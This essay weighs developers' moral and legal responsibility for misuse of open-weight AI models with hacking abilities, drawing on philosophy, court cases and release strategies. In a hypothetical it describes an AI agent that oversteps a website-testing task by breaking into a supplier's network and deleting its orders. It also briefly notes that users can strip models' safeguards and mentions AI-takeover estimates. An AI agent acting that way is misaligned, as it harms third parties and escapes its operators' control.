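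Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in this position should vote, or should at least act only if they think a majority would agree. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists did something similar when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where attendees broadly agreed on safety guidelines. AI companies could hold a vote, though it would leave out most of the people who might get hurt. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest that everyone affected might deserve a say.

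They also consider whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, so a rule that discourages people from acting alone can protect a bad consensus.

The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block something good. If a shared program to protect hospitals needs ten companies to take part, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the program has a 65% chance of failing, so a company can't assume that refusing is the cautious choice.

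### Whether withholding is innocent

Withholding a model is usually an act, just as publishing it is, though people often talk as if it were doing nothing. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access, so it decides who may use the model, for what purposes and at what price. It may turn away a dissident or a small security team, and it is responsible for those decisions as it would be for a release.

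A laboratory also profits from its restrictions. Commey notes that it keeps its subscription income whether or not they protect anyone, so it may restrict access more than the public interest requires. A company can also publish too quickly, for instance when a free model would hurt a competitor and misuse would harm strangers.

Williams used the term "negative responsibility" for the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He rejected the idea, but thought that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences must accept it. That is awkward for a developer who defends a release by saying that its consequences were good on the whole, because the same reasoning makes a developer that withholds a useful model answerable for every attack the model would have stopped. Someone who agrees with Williams can say that those attacks are the attackers' doing.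 But Williams also thought it was bad faith to suppose that people's roles determine everything they are responsible for, so a company can't settle the question by saying that protecting hospitals isn't its business.

Withholding a capability most hurts defenders who can't get it elsewhere. Hugging Face had an open model to fall back on when commercial models refused to help, but that option exists only if someone publishes such a model.

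Withholding can also concentrate power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", an economy in which small businesses and public agencies automate their work with tools they can only rent. The essay argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have reasonably confident evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and laboratories that make DNA to order checking who is buying it. The essay would still require outside testing before release and a written explanation of the decision.

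The principle is reasonable for governments, which can easily ban things out of fear, but the essay's evidence is dated. In August 2025 the essay could claim that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. Governments now have to account for models that can build working exploits on their own.

Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe, because the models' abilities are growing quickly and nobody can recall a published model once evidence of harm appears. They want companies to demonstrate safety before publishing a powerful model, with stricter requirements for more dangerous ones. Taken too far, that standard would keep almost all models closed, since no one can prove that a general-purpose tool will never help a criminal.

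A temporary delay can be better than publishing at once or withholding a model forever. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 20 units and has a 10% chance of also causing harm worth 100. Publishing at once is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average. If a test can reliably show whether the harm would occur, and waiting for it loses 2 units of value whatever the result, the developer can publish only if the test finds no danger. That policy is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 on average, while withholding the model forever is worth 0. But real tests miss some dangers, and waiting doesn't protect anyone if a rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. A developer that withholds a model should therefore be able to say what it is waiting to find out and roughly how long that will take.

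A 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, shows why whether a release does more good than harm is a different question from whether a developer has the authority to make it. The author estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. The author stressed that this figure was very uncertain, but still thought that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep AI under control and the public would learn what AI can do. The author put the chance that AI would eventually take over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh many deaths.

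One reader replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and had hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit to safety research by publishing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones.

Despite this favorable view of the consequences, the author refused to campaign for such releases and called them a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take. The author made an exception for releases chosen by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly. That seems right, because a company that expects its release to kill some people and save more may have a justification, but it has no obvious right to make that choice for the people who would die. A company that keeps a lifesaving tool from the public based on its own forecast has a similar problem.

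### Giving defenders a head start

Defender-first release, which Z.ai tried for two weeks with GLM-5.3, is an attempt to get the benefits of both publishing and withholding. It works only if the selected defenders finish putting their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, if defenders deploy protection at an average rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

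μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where λ is again the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. The middle column of the table uses the model's baseline rates. The last column uses Commey's example of slow defenders facing fast adversaries.

| Length of head start | Defenders need 5 months on average, adversaries about a year | Defenders need 2 years on average, adversaries 3 months |
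|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

A one-year head start is nearly as good as a permanent one in both columns, because by then either the defenders have finished or the adversaries have usually found another route. Defenders who are too slow can benefit a lot from help installing repairs faster, but not much from a longer head start. The rates are only illustrative, and a company that can update millions of browsers in a few days will do much better than the table shows.

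The formula covers one typical defender, so it doesn't show how many people the program protects. Somebody has to choose the members, and large companies with security teams are the easiest to include. Members can protect outsiders by fixing software that everyone uses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, but they can't repair an old machine in a hospital that doesn't know about the program. The hospital gets no head start.

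The developer therefore has to decide when the head start should end. Commey suggests tying it to what the defenders have achieved, such as tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source software, and support for organizations that couldn't install the patches alone. That would be fairer to the hospital than a fixed date. But it could become an excuse to delay the release indefinitely, and a rival can make the plan pointless by publishing first.

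Governments can pass on some of the benefit without distributing the model. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks reports of flaws found with AI's help and sends them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. It had begun to receive and rank them, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether an early-access program is protecting the public or only giving its members a better tool.

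## Whether a user's free choice clears the developer

A developer that gave defenders no head start can still point out that someone else chose the target, used the tool to break in and took the money. Gobronidze made this kind of argument when he blamed the people who misuse PimEyes and not the company. The fifth premise of the level-playing-field defense, that people who choose to do harm with a capability are responsible for that harm, is right about the users. But it clears the developer only if a user's guilt also removes the guilt of whoever supplied the tool.

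### When a later choice breaks the chain

The best-known argument that a user's free choice can clear the developer comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They thought that people looking for the cause of a harm normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed act. Suppose a farmer leaves a ladder against a barn. If the wind blows it onto a passerby, we say the farmer caused the injury. But if a burglar uses it to climb into a neighbor's bedroom, we say the burglar caused the theft, and we treat the ladder as part of the background. The burglar is an intervening agent, a person whose free and informed act comes between someone else's earlier contribution and the harm.

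The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning to a supplier in 2007. Kennedy had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges overturned Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man had made a voluntary and informed decision. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) criticizes this approach, arguing that it is strange to treat an addict craving a dose as a model of free choice. The reasoning fits much better when a thief downloads an AI model and spends weeks planning to rob a bank with it.

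Honoré later defended such a limit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He thought people would lose their sense of who they are if they had to share every success and failure with everyone who made it possible. A student who passed an exam would have to share the credit equally with parents, teachers, doctors and whoever paid the fees. By the same reasoning, a chemist who discovers a drug with an open model deserves the credit, and the developer doesn't. This is awkward for developers, who like to cite such discoveries. They can still count the drug among the good effects of the release, but only if they also count the burglaries among the bad ones.

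Hart and Honoré were also right that people usually give importance to choice when they judge what caused a harm. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, found good support for this in psychology experiments. But people can agree about which act caused a harm and still disagree about who should be held responsible for it. Honoré acknowledged this objection in his encyclopedia entry.

Even in law, only some later acts break the chain of causation. Michael Moore's newer entry of the same name in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what British and American courts look for. The later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without being threatened, and from a motive the first person didn't supply. Their fault must also be more serious than carelessness, which usually means they intended the harm.

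The requirement of serious fault matters for AI agents because they carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose a small firm tells an agent built on an open model to test the firm's own website, and the agent gets into a supplier's network and deletes its orders. The firm may have been careless, but nobody chose the attack, so no deliberate act comes between the developer and the harm. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that someone who delegates a job to an agent remains responsible for what it foreseeably does. They are more lenient toward a toolmaker whose safeguards worked until somebody swapped in a stronger model that got past them in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. That is a good excuse, but it doesn't cover harm the toolmaker could reasonably have anticipated.

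The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the theory itself. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more predictable the act is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. He also considered how much prompting the second person needed. If a little was enough, that person's own character explains most of what follows, but if it took a great deal, the act belongs partly to whoever did the prompting.

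Feinberg's two points lead to different conclusions about a published tool. One counts against the developer, who can fully expect some of a million users to commit crimes. The other favors the developer when the user is a ransomware gang, which is already looking for victims and needs only a slight nudge. That defense is weaker for the developer of an image generator when the user is a schoolboy who had no criminal plans until he found an easy way to make a fake nude picture of a classmate.

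### Why one person's guilt doesn't use up another's

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that a person's free act by itself reduces the responsibility of someone who acted earlier. Suppose a woman hires a killer who acts freely and knowingly, and so deserves full blame for the murder. If his guilt reduced hers, she could make herself less guilty by finding a more willing killer.

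Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, compares two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, he shoots Mouzone himself. In the second, he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar could resist the urge for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone, as Stringer expected. Both methods have an 80% chance of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases, even though Omar is also fully to blame in the second. The reason is that each time Stringer does something under his direct control to bring about Mouzone's death, and it works as he intended.

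Many philosophers would say that only Omar can be responsible for the killing, and that Stringer is responsible for what he told Omar or for the resulting death. The difference hardly matters to a developer, which would still be to blame for a death. A more important limit of the comparison is that Stringer wanted Mouzone to die, while few developers want anyone to misuse their tools. Blomberg thinks that people can also be responsible for someone else's wrong through recklessness or negligence, though they then deserve less than full blame.

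The Welsh legal scholar Glanville Williams held that a free choice breaks the causal chain, so only the last person to make one is responsible for the result, "along with his accomplices". Even on this strict view, a user's free choice clears the developer only if the developer is not an accomplice.

### What makes a supplier complicit

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, whatever difference that part makes. A lookout is accountable for a robbery even if no police officer ever walks by. A developer that posts a model and hopes nobody misuses it isn't intentionally taking part in anyone's crime, so it isn't complicit in Kutz's sense. It could still be accountable for the harmful effects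 of its own conduct.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, a supplier can be complicit without wanting the crime to succeed. The supplier must have contributed voluntarily, must have known or been in a position where it should have known that it was contributing to a wrong, and must have made a contribution that could have been essential. Sharing the criminal's purpose makes the supplier more blameworthy. The factors combine roughly as follows:

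blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is how responsible the supplier is for its own contribution, which depends on what it knew and how freely it acted. *B* is how bad the wrong is. *C* is the weight of the contribution, including how central it was and whether the supplier could still undo it. *S* is how far the supplier shares the criminal's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows which excuses work. If a supplier could not have known what would happen, *R* is zero, so the blame is too. *S* is zero if the supplier didn't share the criminal's purpose, but the first half of the formula still applies.

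A supplier can deserve blame for contributing to harm before anyone considers its reasons. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in neighboring countries, took control of them and diverted the aid. Agencies had to choose between helping the killers by staying and abandoning refugees by leaving. Lepora and Goodin's account allows that an agency could be complicit and still be right to stay. The developer of a valuable tool may likewise be able to defend its decision, though it would have to admit its part in the harm.

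### Three suppliers of the same tool

Suppose a broker, a shop and a publisher each have the same program for breaking into networks. The broker sells it to a gang it knows attacks hospitals. The shop sells it to anyone who pays. The publisher puts it online, free for everyone.

| Criterion | Broker | Shop | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows who will attack | Knows its customers' names but not their plans | Knows no names, but can be almost sure that someone will attack |
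| Causal contribution | Equips one gang | Equips any customer who turns to crime, and can stop selling | Equips any criminal who gets a copy, and can't take it back |
| Shared purpose | Possible, especially if it profits from each attack | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Centrality | Low if the gang has other suppliers | Higher for customers who know no broker | Highest for people who would never have paid or searched for a tool |

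The knowledge row needs some arithmetic. Suppose that one user in 100,000 will attack a hospital, independently of the others. If the shop has 1,000 customers, the chance that at least one of them will do so is about 1%. If a million people download the publisher's copy, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 99.995%

and the publisher should expect about ten attackers. The publisher knows less than the shop about any individual, but it can be far more certain that somebody will get hurt.

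Treating everyone alike does help show that the publisher doesn't share the gang's purpose. The broker may want only its fee and not care whether hospitals suffer, but it has a stake in the attacks if it takes a share of each ransom or advises the gang on targets. The publisher gives the gang nothing that it doesn't also give hospitals, and it earns nothing when an attack succeeds, which is good evidence that it doesn't intend the harm.

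Publishing an attack tool to the whole world isn't conclusive evidence that the publisher meant no harm, because someone who wanted hospitals to suffer could do the same. Judging the publisher's intent requires looking at what else it did. If it built the program to work only on hospital equipment and announced it on a forum for criminals, the fact that doctors could also download it would be very weak evidence of good intent.

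Centrality depends on the attacker's other options, so the argument that others would have had the capability anyway matters here. A gang with three brokers hardly needs the publisher, but a bored teenager who knows no brokers can't do without it. For any single attack, the broker still seems the most blameworthy, because it knew whom it was helping and what they meant to do. But the publisher may contribute to many more attacks than the broker, and it can't stop contributing when it learns of them.

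### Harm that the developer doesn't want

Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking treats everyone on the sidewalk alike. If a brick hits a pedestrian, the fact that it could have hit anyone shows only that the thrower had no grudge against the victim. People are reckless when they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Neither fault requires a particular victim or a wish to hurt anyone. A developer that publishes to everyone can therefore credibly deny that it meant harm, but it may still have been careless.

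The word "unjustified" is important. Drug companies know that some patients will react badly to a vaccine, and they aren't reckless if it saves many more people than it harms. Philosophers often use the doctrine of double effect to decide when someone may knowingly cause harm as a side effect. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, and its usual version has four conditions:

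1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Publishing a program is not wrong in itself, and universal access is evidence that the developer meets the second condition. But the developer can still fail the third. If it releases a hacking tool because it expects a wave of break-ins to frighten companies into fixing their systems, it is using the victims' losses as the means to better security. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, once raised the idea that ransomware attacks on American cities might be the government's way of toughening them up, though he called it crazy and said he didn't believe it. A developer that hopes the threat of attack alone will be enough is in a better position, because its plan can work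 without any victims.

The fourth condition is the proportionality condition, and treating everyone alike does nothing to satisfy it. Michael Walzer, who applied double effect to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought the condition also needed strengthening, and argued that soldiers must try to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model today would do 100 units of good and 60 of harm, while waiting for a month of testing would change this to 95 units of good and 20 of harm. Publishing today would do more good than harm, but compared with waiting, it would add only 5 units of good and 40 of harm. A developer that published today only to beat a competitor would fail Walzer's test.

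Judith Jarvis Thomson and other critics of double effect argue that a person's intentions matter for judging the person but don't decide whether the act is permissible. If they are right, a developer gains even less by proving that it meant no harm. It would have to defend the release by its effects and the rights of the people involved.

### How far the gunmaker comparison goes

Gobronidze compared PimEyes to a gunmaker, and the comparison has some force. Most people wouldn't blame a company for a robbery just because the robber used one of its pistols. But people who make the comparison often assume that gunmakers have no further responsibility once they have sold a gun, which supporters of gun control dispute.

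Miessler noticed that he favored both gun control and free hacking tools, and asked whether the two views were consistent. He decided that the effect of a weapon depends on where people introduce it. One more gun might deter burglars in one town and mostly lead to accidents in another. Likewise, a published hacking tool does good if its targets can learn from it, so he leaned heavily toward publishing more tools where they can, and was willing to discuss controls where learning is impossible or pointless. He also quoted a 2018 survey of 3,160 organizations with a chief information officer, in which 35% had no cybersecurity staff, and so had nobody to learn from an attack.

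The comparison with guns fails in several ways, starting with copying. A factory has to build every pistol, and a stolen pistol arms one person at a time. A gunmaker can stop production or recall a faulty model, and the police can seize a gun. Downloaded weights stay on people's computers even if the developer regrets the release, and those people can make more copies for almost nothing.

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must run a background check before most sales. Some customers get around it, for example by sending someone else to buy the gun, and private sellers often don't have to check. But someone who downloads a model from a public website usually faces no comparable check. The gunmaker can also point to the wholesalers and dealers between its factory and the customer, whereas a developer that posts weights online often deals with the user directly.

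Design and marketing also differ. A pistol works the same way for a burglar as for a homeowner, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, though a skilled user can remove that training. The developer also decides which skills to train. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, which is a more specific choice than making a model that happens to be good at programming. A developer that advertised a model as never refusing would invite different customers from one that advertised it to network administrators.

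Some differences favor the developer. A gun works by injuring or threatening people, even when a police officer uses it, while a general-purpose model is used mostly for tasks like writing emails and making spreadsheets. The model can also help repair the flaws it finds. The developer therefore has more benefits to weigh against the harm than a gunmaker does, but it has fewer ways to limit that harm after release.

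### How American courts treat suppliers

American courts have recently decided several cases about suppliers who treat all their customers alike. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS, whose supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It criticized a lower court for focusing on the platforms' value to ISIS instead of whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack.

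Equal treatment mattered to that result. The Nation's *The Supreme Court Has Decided Not to Break the Internet—Yet* noted that the family had not shown that ISIS got anything from Twitter that other users didn't. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, highlighted the Court's remark that the companies' recommendation algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content".

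Mexico's government lost a similar case two years later, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It accused seven American gunmakers of aiding illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels, and argued that the companies knew which dealers were responsible. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that Mexico had described indifference to the illegal sales rather than assistance with them. Ordinary merchants don't become accomplices just by knowing that some customers will misuse their goods. Mexico also objected to guns with names such as "El Jefe" that appealed to cartel members, but the justices replied that many law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like them too.

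Kagan contrasted the gunmakers with a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943. It sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, while a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. That is 300 to 360 times the usual amount of morphine. The pharmacy also offered him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and ignored warnings from law enforcement. The pharmacy resembles the broker in the earlier example, whereas the gunmakers gave the suspect dealers no special treatment.

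The Court did not decide that the gunmakers had been careful. Mexico mostly alleged negligence, but a federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit. The statute has an exception for gunmakers that knowingly break the law, so Mexico had to argue that the companies were accomplices. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasizes that gun companies can still lose some cases. The statute doesn't protect software developers, so an AI company can't rely on the ruling to show that equal treatment defeats a claim of negligence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico was objecting to practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). The lack of a prohibition is a good reason for a judge to leave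 a practice alone, but it doesn't show that the practice is blameless.

Suppliers have lost in court when they encouraged the misuse. The distributors of the file-sharing software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) promoted it as a way to copy music and films illegally, advertised to users of earlier piracy services, and made more money the more people used it. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable, even though anyone could download the software and it had lawful uses. Two decades earlier, the Court had cleared Sony over the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to pirate television programs or to record them and watch them later.

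In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections were being used to share music illegally, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright violations only if it encouraged them or offered a service that was good for little else, so knowing about the violations is not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) observed that the majority seemed to reject a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a supplier could be liable for knowingly and substantially contributing to violations.

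Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule much too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to someone who admitted that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept the older principle that a supplier can intend a result by being practically certain of it, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. But she also required specific knowledge, and Cox usually didn't know which member of a household had broken the law. A developer that is 99.995% sure somebody will misuse its model, but doesn't know who, would probably escape liability under her approach too.

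Courts have reasons for requiring this that are unrelated to blame. A jury needs evidence about a particular act, and judges may fear that companies will cut off innocent customers to avoid enormous damages. Someone judging whether a developer behaved well doesn't have these constraints, and can ask whether the developer should have foreseen ten attackers even if it couldn't have named any of them.

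The Cox case also shows why a ban on misuse is better evidence of a company's intent than of its care in preventing misuse. Cox's contracts prohibited piracy, and the company said that its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the violations it learned about. The record companies replied that Cox had permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for piracy while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. PimEyes makes users agree to search only for their own faces. In an October 2025 letter to the company, Blackburn objected that this shifts responsibility to users, and asked how PimEyes checked that they complied. The licence for an open-weight model can also forbid crime, but the developer usually can't see whether anyone obeys it.

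### The case for a right to publish

If suppliers were to blame for every crime they could foresee, nobody could safely publish a street map or a chemistry textbook. So many people use maps that some burglar certainly will, so by the calculation about a million downloads, the mapmaker would be to blame too. A supplier therefore can't be to blame just because somebody is almost certain to misuse a tool. Most people also wouldn't want every toolmaker to investigate its customers. Many people with unusual but innocent purposes would fail the checks, and companies would gain a great deal of power over what everyone else may do.

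Restrictions on security tools have hindered legitimate security work before. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to their list of items for governments to control. Happe and colleagues report that the rules hindered researchers who share information about flaws across borders, as well as programs that pay people to report flaws. After protests from researchers and large software companies, the United States declined to adopt the rules as written, and negotiators narrowed them. A developer that publishes despite some foreseeable misuse may be avoiding a similar mistake.

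Publishing software can also be a form of speech. Peter Junger, an American law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. People can read source code and learn from it, as they can from an essay. This argument applies less clearly to a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that researchers study but nobody reads.

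In his 1972 essay "A Theory of Freedom of Expression", the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not silence people merely because their words might persuade someone that a crime is worth committing, since the listener has to judge those reasons and decide. He thought that giving people the means to commit a crime was different. He imagined a misanthrope who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen from common ingredients, and thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. The misanthrope's act is worse because he offers the recipe to everyone on the same terms.

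Most software is much more like the map than the recipe. When a tool has many good uses and can do only limited harm, and its developer neither encouraged misuse nor ignored an easy way to prevent it, the right to publish seems strong enough that only the criminal deserves blame. A model that can help with a spreadsheet and with nerve gas resembles both the map and the recipe. Being general-purpose therefore isn't enough to clear its developer, who has to consider how much the model would help people do the worst things they could use it for.

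A right to publish would also mainly limit what governments may forbid. A newspaper may have the right to print a police informant's name. But if gangsters read it and murder the informant, an editor who foresaw this and printed the name for no good reason is also to blame.

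## How responsibility is divided when many people contribute

If an editor and a gangster can both be to blame for a murder, a developer and a thief can both be to blame for a break-in. But many people handle a published model before one of them uses it to do harm, and the sixth premise of the level-playing-field defense is that dividing responsibility among them all leaves the developer with almost none.

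### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He pointed out that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever was in charge or the whole organization. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

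The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. In the 1980s, software errors had made a radiation machine called the Therac-25 give several patients massive overdoses, and it was hard to say which of the people behind the machine should be held accountable. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount that she described four barriers to accountability. The first was many hands, and the others were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a person, and letting companies own software without being liable for the harm it does.

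All four have counterparts in open-weight AI. A developer can point to everyone else who handled the model, say that no safeguard survives tampering, or complain that the model "went rogue". It can also publish under a licence that disclaims all liability while still gaining customers and prestige from the model.

These barriers make it harder to identify who is responsible, but that doesn't mean there is less responsibility. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individuals can't be responsible for what several people bring about together.

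Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggested describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no single person caused all the damage from a huge oil spill, but investigators may be able to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also thought executives can't plead ignorance just because they didn't foresee what a particular crew would do, since they should have known that crews sometimes skip steps. Likewise, nobody can say who caused a rise in cybercrime, but a company's records may well show who decided to publish a model without checking whether it could write exploits. That person can be responsible without having known which user would misuse it.

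Thompson accepted that in some disasters, the people involved cannot fairly be held responsible for all of the harm, even collectively. For these cases, he wanted organizations to appoint specific people to look for defects and correct them, so that it would be clear whom to blame if they failed. He admitted it was ironic that this would involve even more people.

### Dividing by the number of contributors

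Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model with safeguards against its use for hacking, and a website that hosts models distributes it. A third party removes the safeguards and uploads the altered copy. A user in another country downloads that copy and uses it to break into a small clinic's computers and encrypt its records. Restoring them costs the clinic $800,000.

If responsibility is divided equally, the developer's share depends on how many others contributed. With four contributors, the developer would be responsible for a quarter of the damage, or $200,000. If two people had split the third party's work, the developer's share would fall to $160,000, even though it had done the same thing.

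Carter, in *Dilemmas*, retells two cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that show what is wrong with dividing responsibility equally among contributors. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Dividing the lives saved by the number of rescuers credits you with 25 lives if you stay and ten if you leave, so you stay, and ten people die whom you could have saved without any miners dying.

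In the second case there is no fifth person, and all hundred will die unless you join the other three. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere by yourself. If credit is divided equally, you get credit for 25 lives if you join and fifty if you leave, so you leave, and fifty more people die than if you had joined. In both cases you should compare how many people will live in total under each choice. The number of people helping you matters only if it changes those totals.

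The same goes for harm. If nobody else had published a comparable model, the attack on the clinic required the developer, the third party and the user. Each of them made the whole $800,000 difference, so their contributions add up to far more than the damage. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, gives a harmless example in which a debater wins by the votes of two judges out of three. The debater and both judges each made the difference between winning and losing, so three people each account for one whole victory. If the user could easily have used another model, the developer's contribution by this measure might be zero, but it is never a quarter just because four people were involved.

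The clinic needs $800,000 only once, so the repair bill can be shared, and each person has to pay less when more people pay. Blame isn't shared this way, because one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, as with the woman and her hired killer.

Even if blame were divided into shares, the developer's total could still be large, because the developer contributes to every attack that uses its model. Suppose 1,000 users each do $50,000 of damage, and the user deserves 98% of the blame for each attack and the developer 2%. Each user is then responsible for $49,000 of damage, and the developer for $1 million.

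Parfit's book also argued that we must sometimes judge an act as part of what a group does together. He retracted this in *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame. If he was right, a company's managers can't pass their blame on to "the AI industry", but they also don't deserve blame merely for belonging to it.

### Full responsibility for everyone

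Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considered harm that emerges when many people do things that are harmless on their own. He proposed that everyone whose actions contributed should by default be fully responsible for the result, rather than for a small share of it, whatever they intended. They can avoid this responsibility by showing that they were not involved. The idea comes from strict liability, the legal rule under which, for example, the keeper of an animal may have to pay for the damage it does even if the keeper was careful.

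In two Dutch court cases, responsibility depended on how easily each person could fix the problem. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when a third joins, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily drop back. In 1931 it had ruled on a river where three boats were allowed to moor side by side. When a fourth tied up next to them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

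Floridi makes people answerable for harm that has already happened, but his main aim is prevention. If all the cyclists know the rule, each has a reason to watch the others. He accepts that it is sometimes unfair to hold people responsible when they did nothing wrong. In other cases, he thinks announcing the rule in advance makes it fairer, because people can then adjust what they do.

He also worries that the rule might make people too cautious. A prudent cyclist may stop riding in pairs, while a reckless one keeps joining other riders. Similarly, careful AI developers might stop publishing and leave open models to careless developers. He suggests offering incentives, comparable to insurance, for taking reasonable risks, and making each person's responsibility depend on how easily they could have avoided the harm.

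### Duties without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) asked what shoppers and retailers owe to people who make clothes in sweatshops. The retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and a factory owner could say that competition and the companies placing orders left little choice about wages. Young kept ordinary blame, which she called the liability model, for people such as managers who hire thugs to beat workers, but punishing them doesn't absolve everyone else.

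She therefore added a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares a duty to change it, even if they don't deserve blame. They have to work together, since one shopper's boycott won't improve a factory. She also thought this approach was more practical, because people who are accused tend to look for someone else to blame.

Young left open how much each person has to do. According to Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, she later suggested considering each person's power, privilege, interest and collective ability. For open models, a large developer has power over what gets published and is privileged because it profits from it. Clinics have the strongest interest in better security, and hospital associations have the collective ability to demand it. Young expected victims to do their part, but only with other people's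 support.

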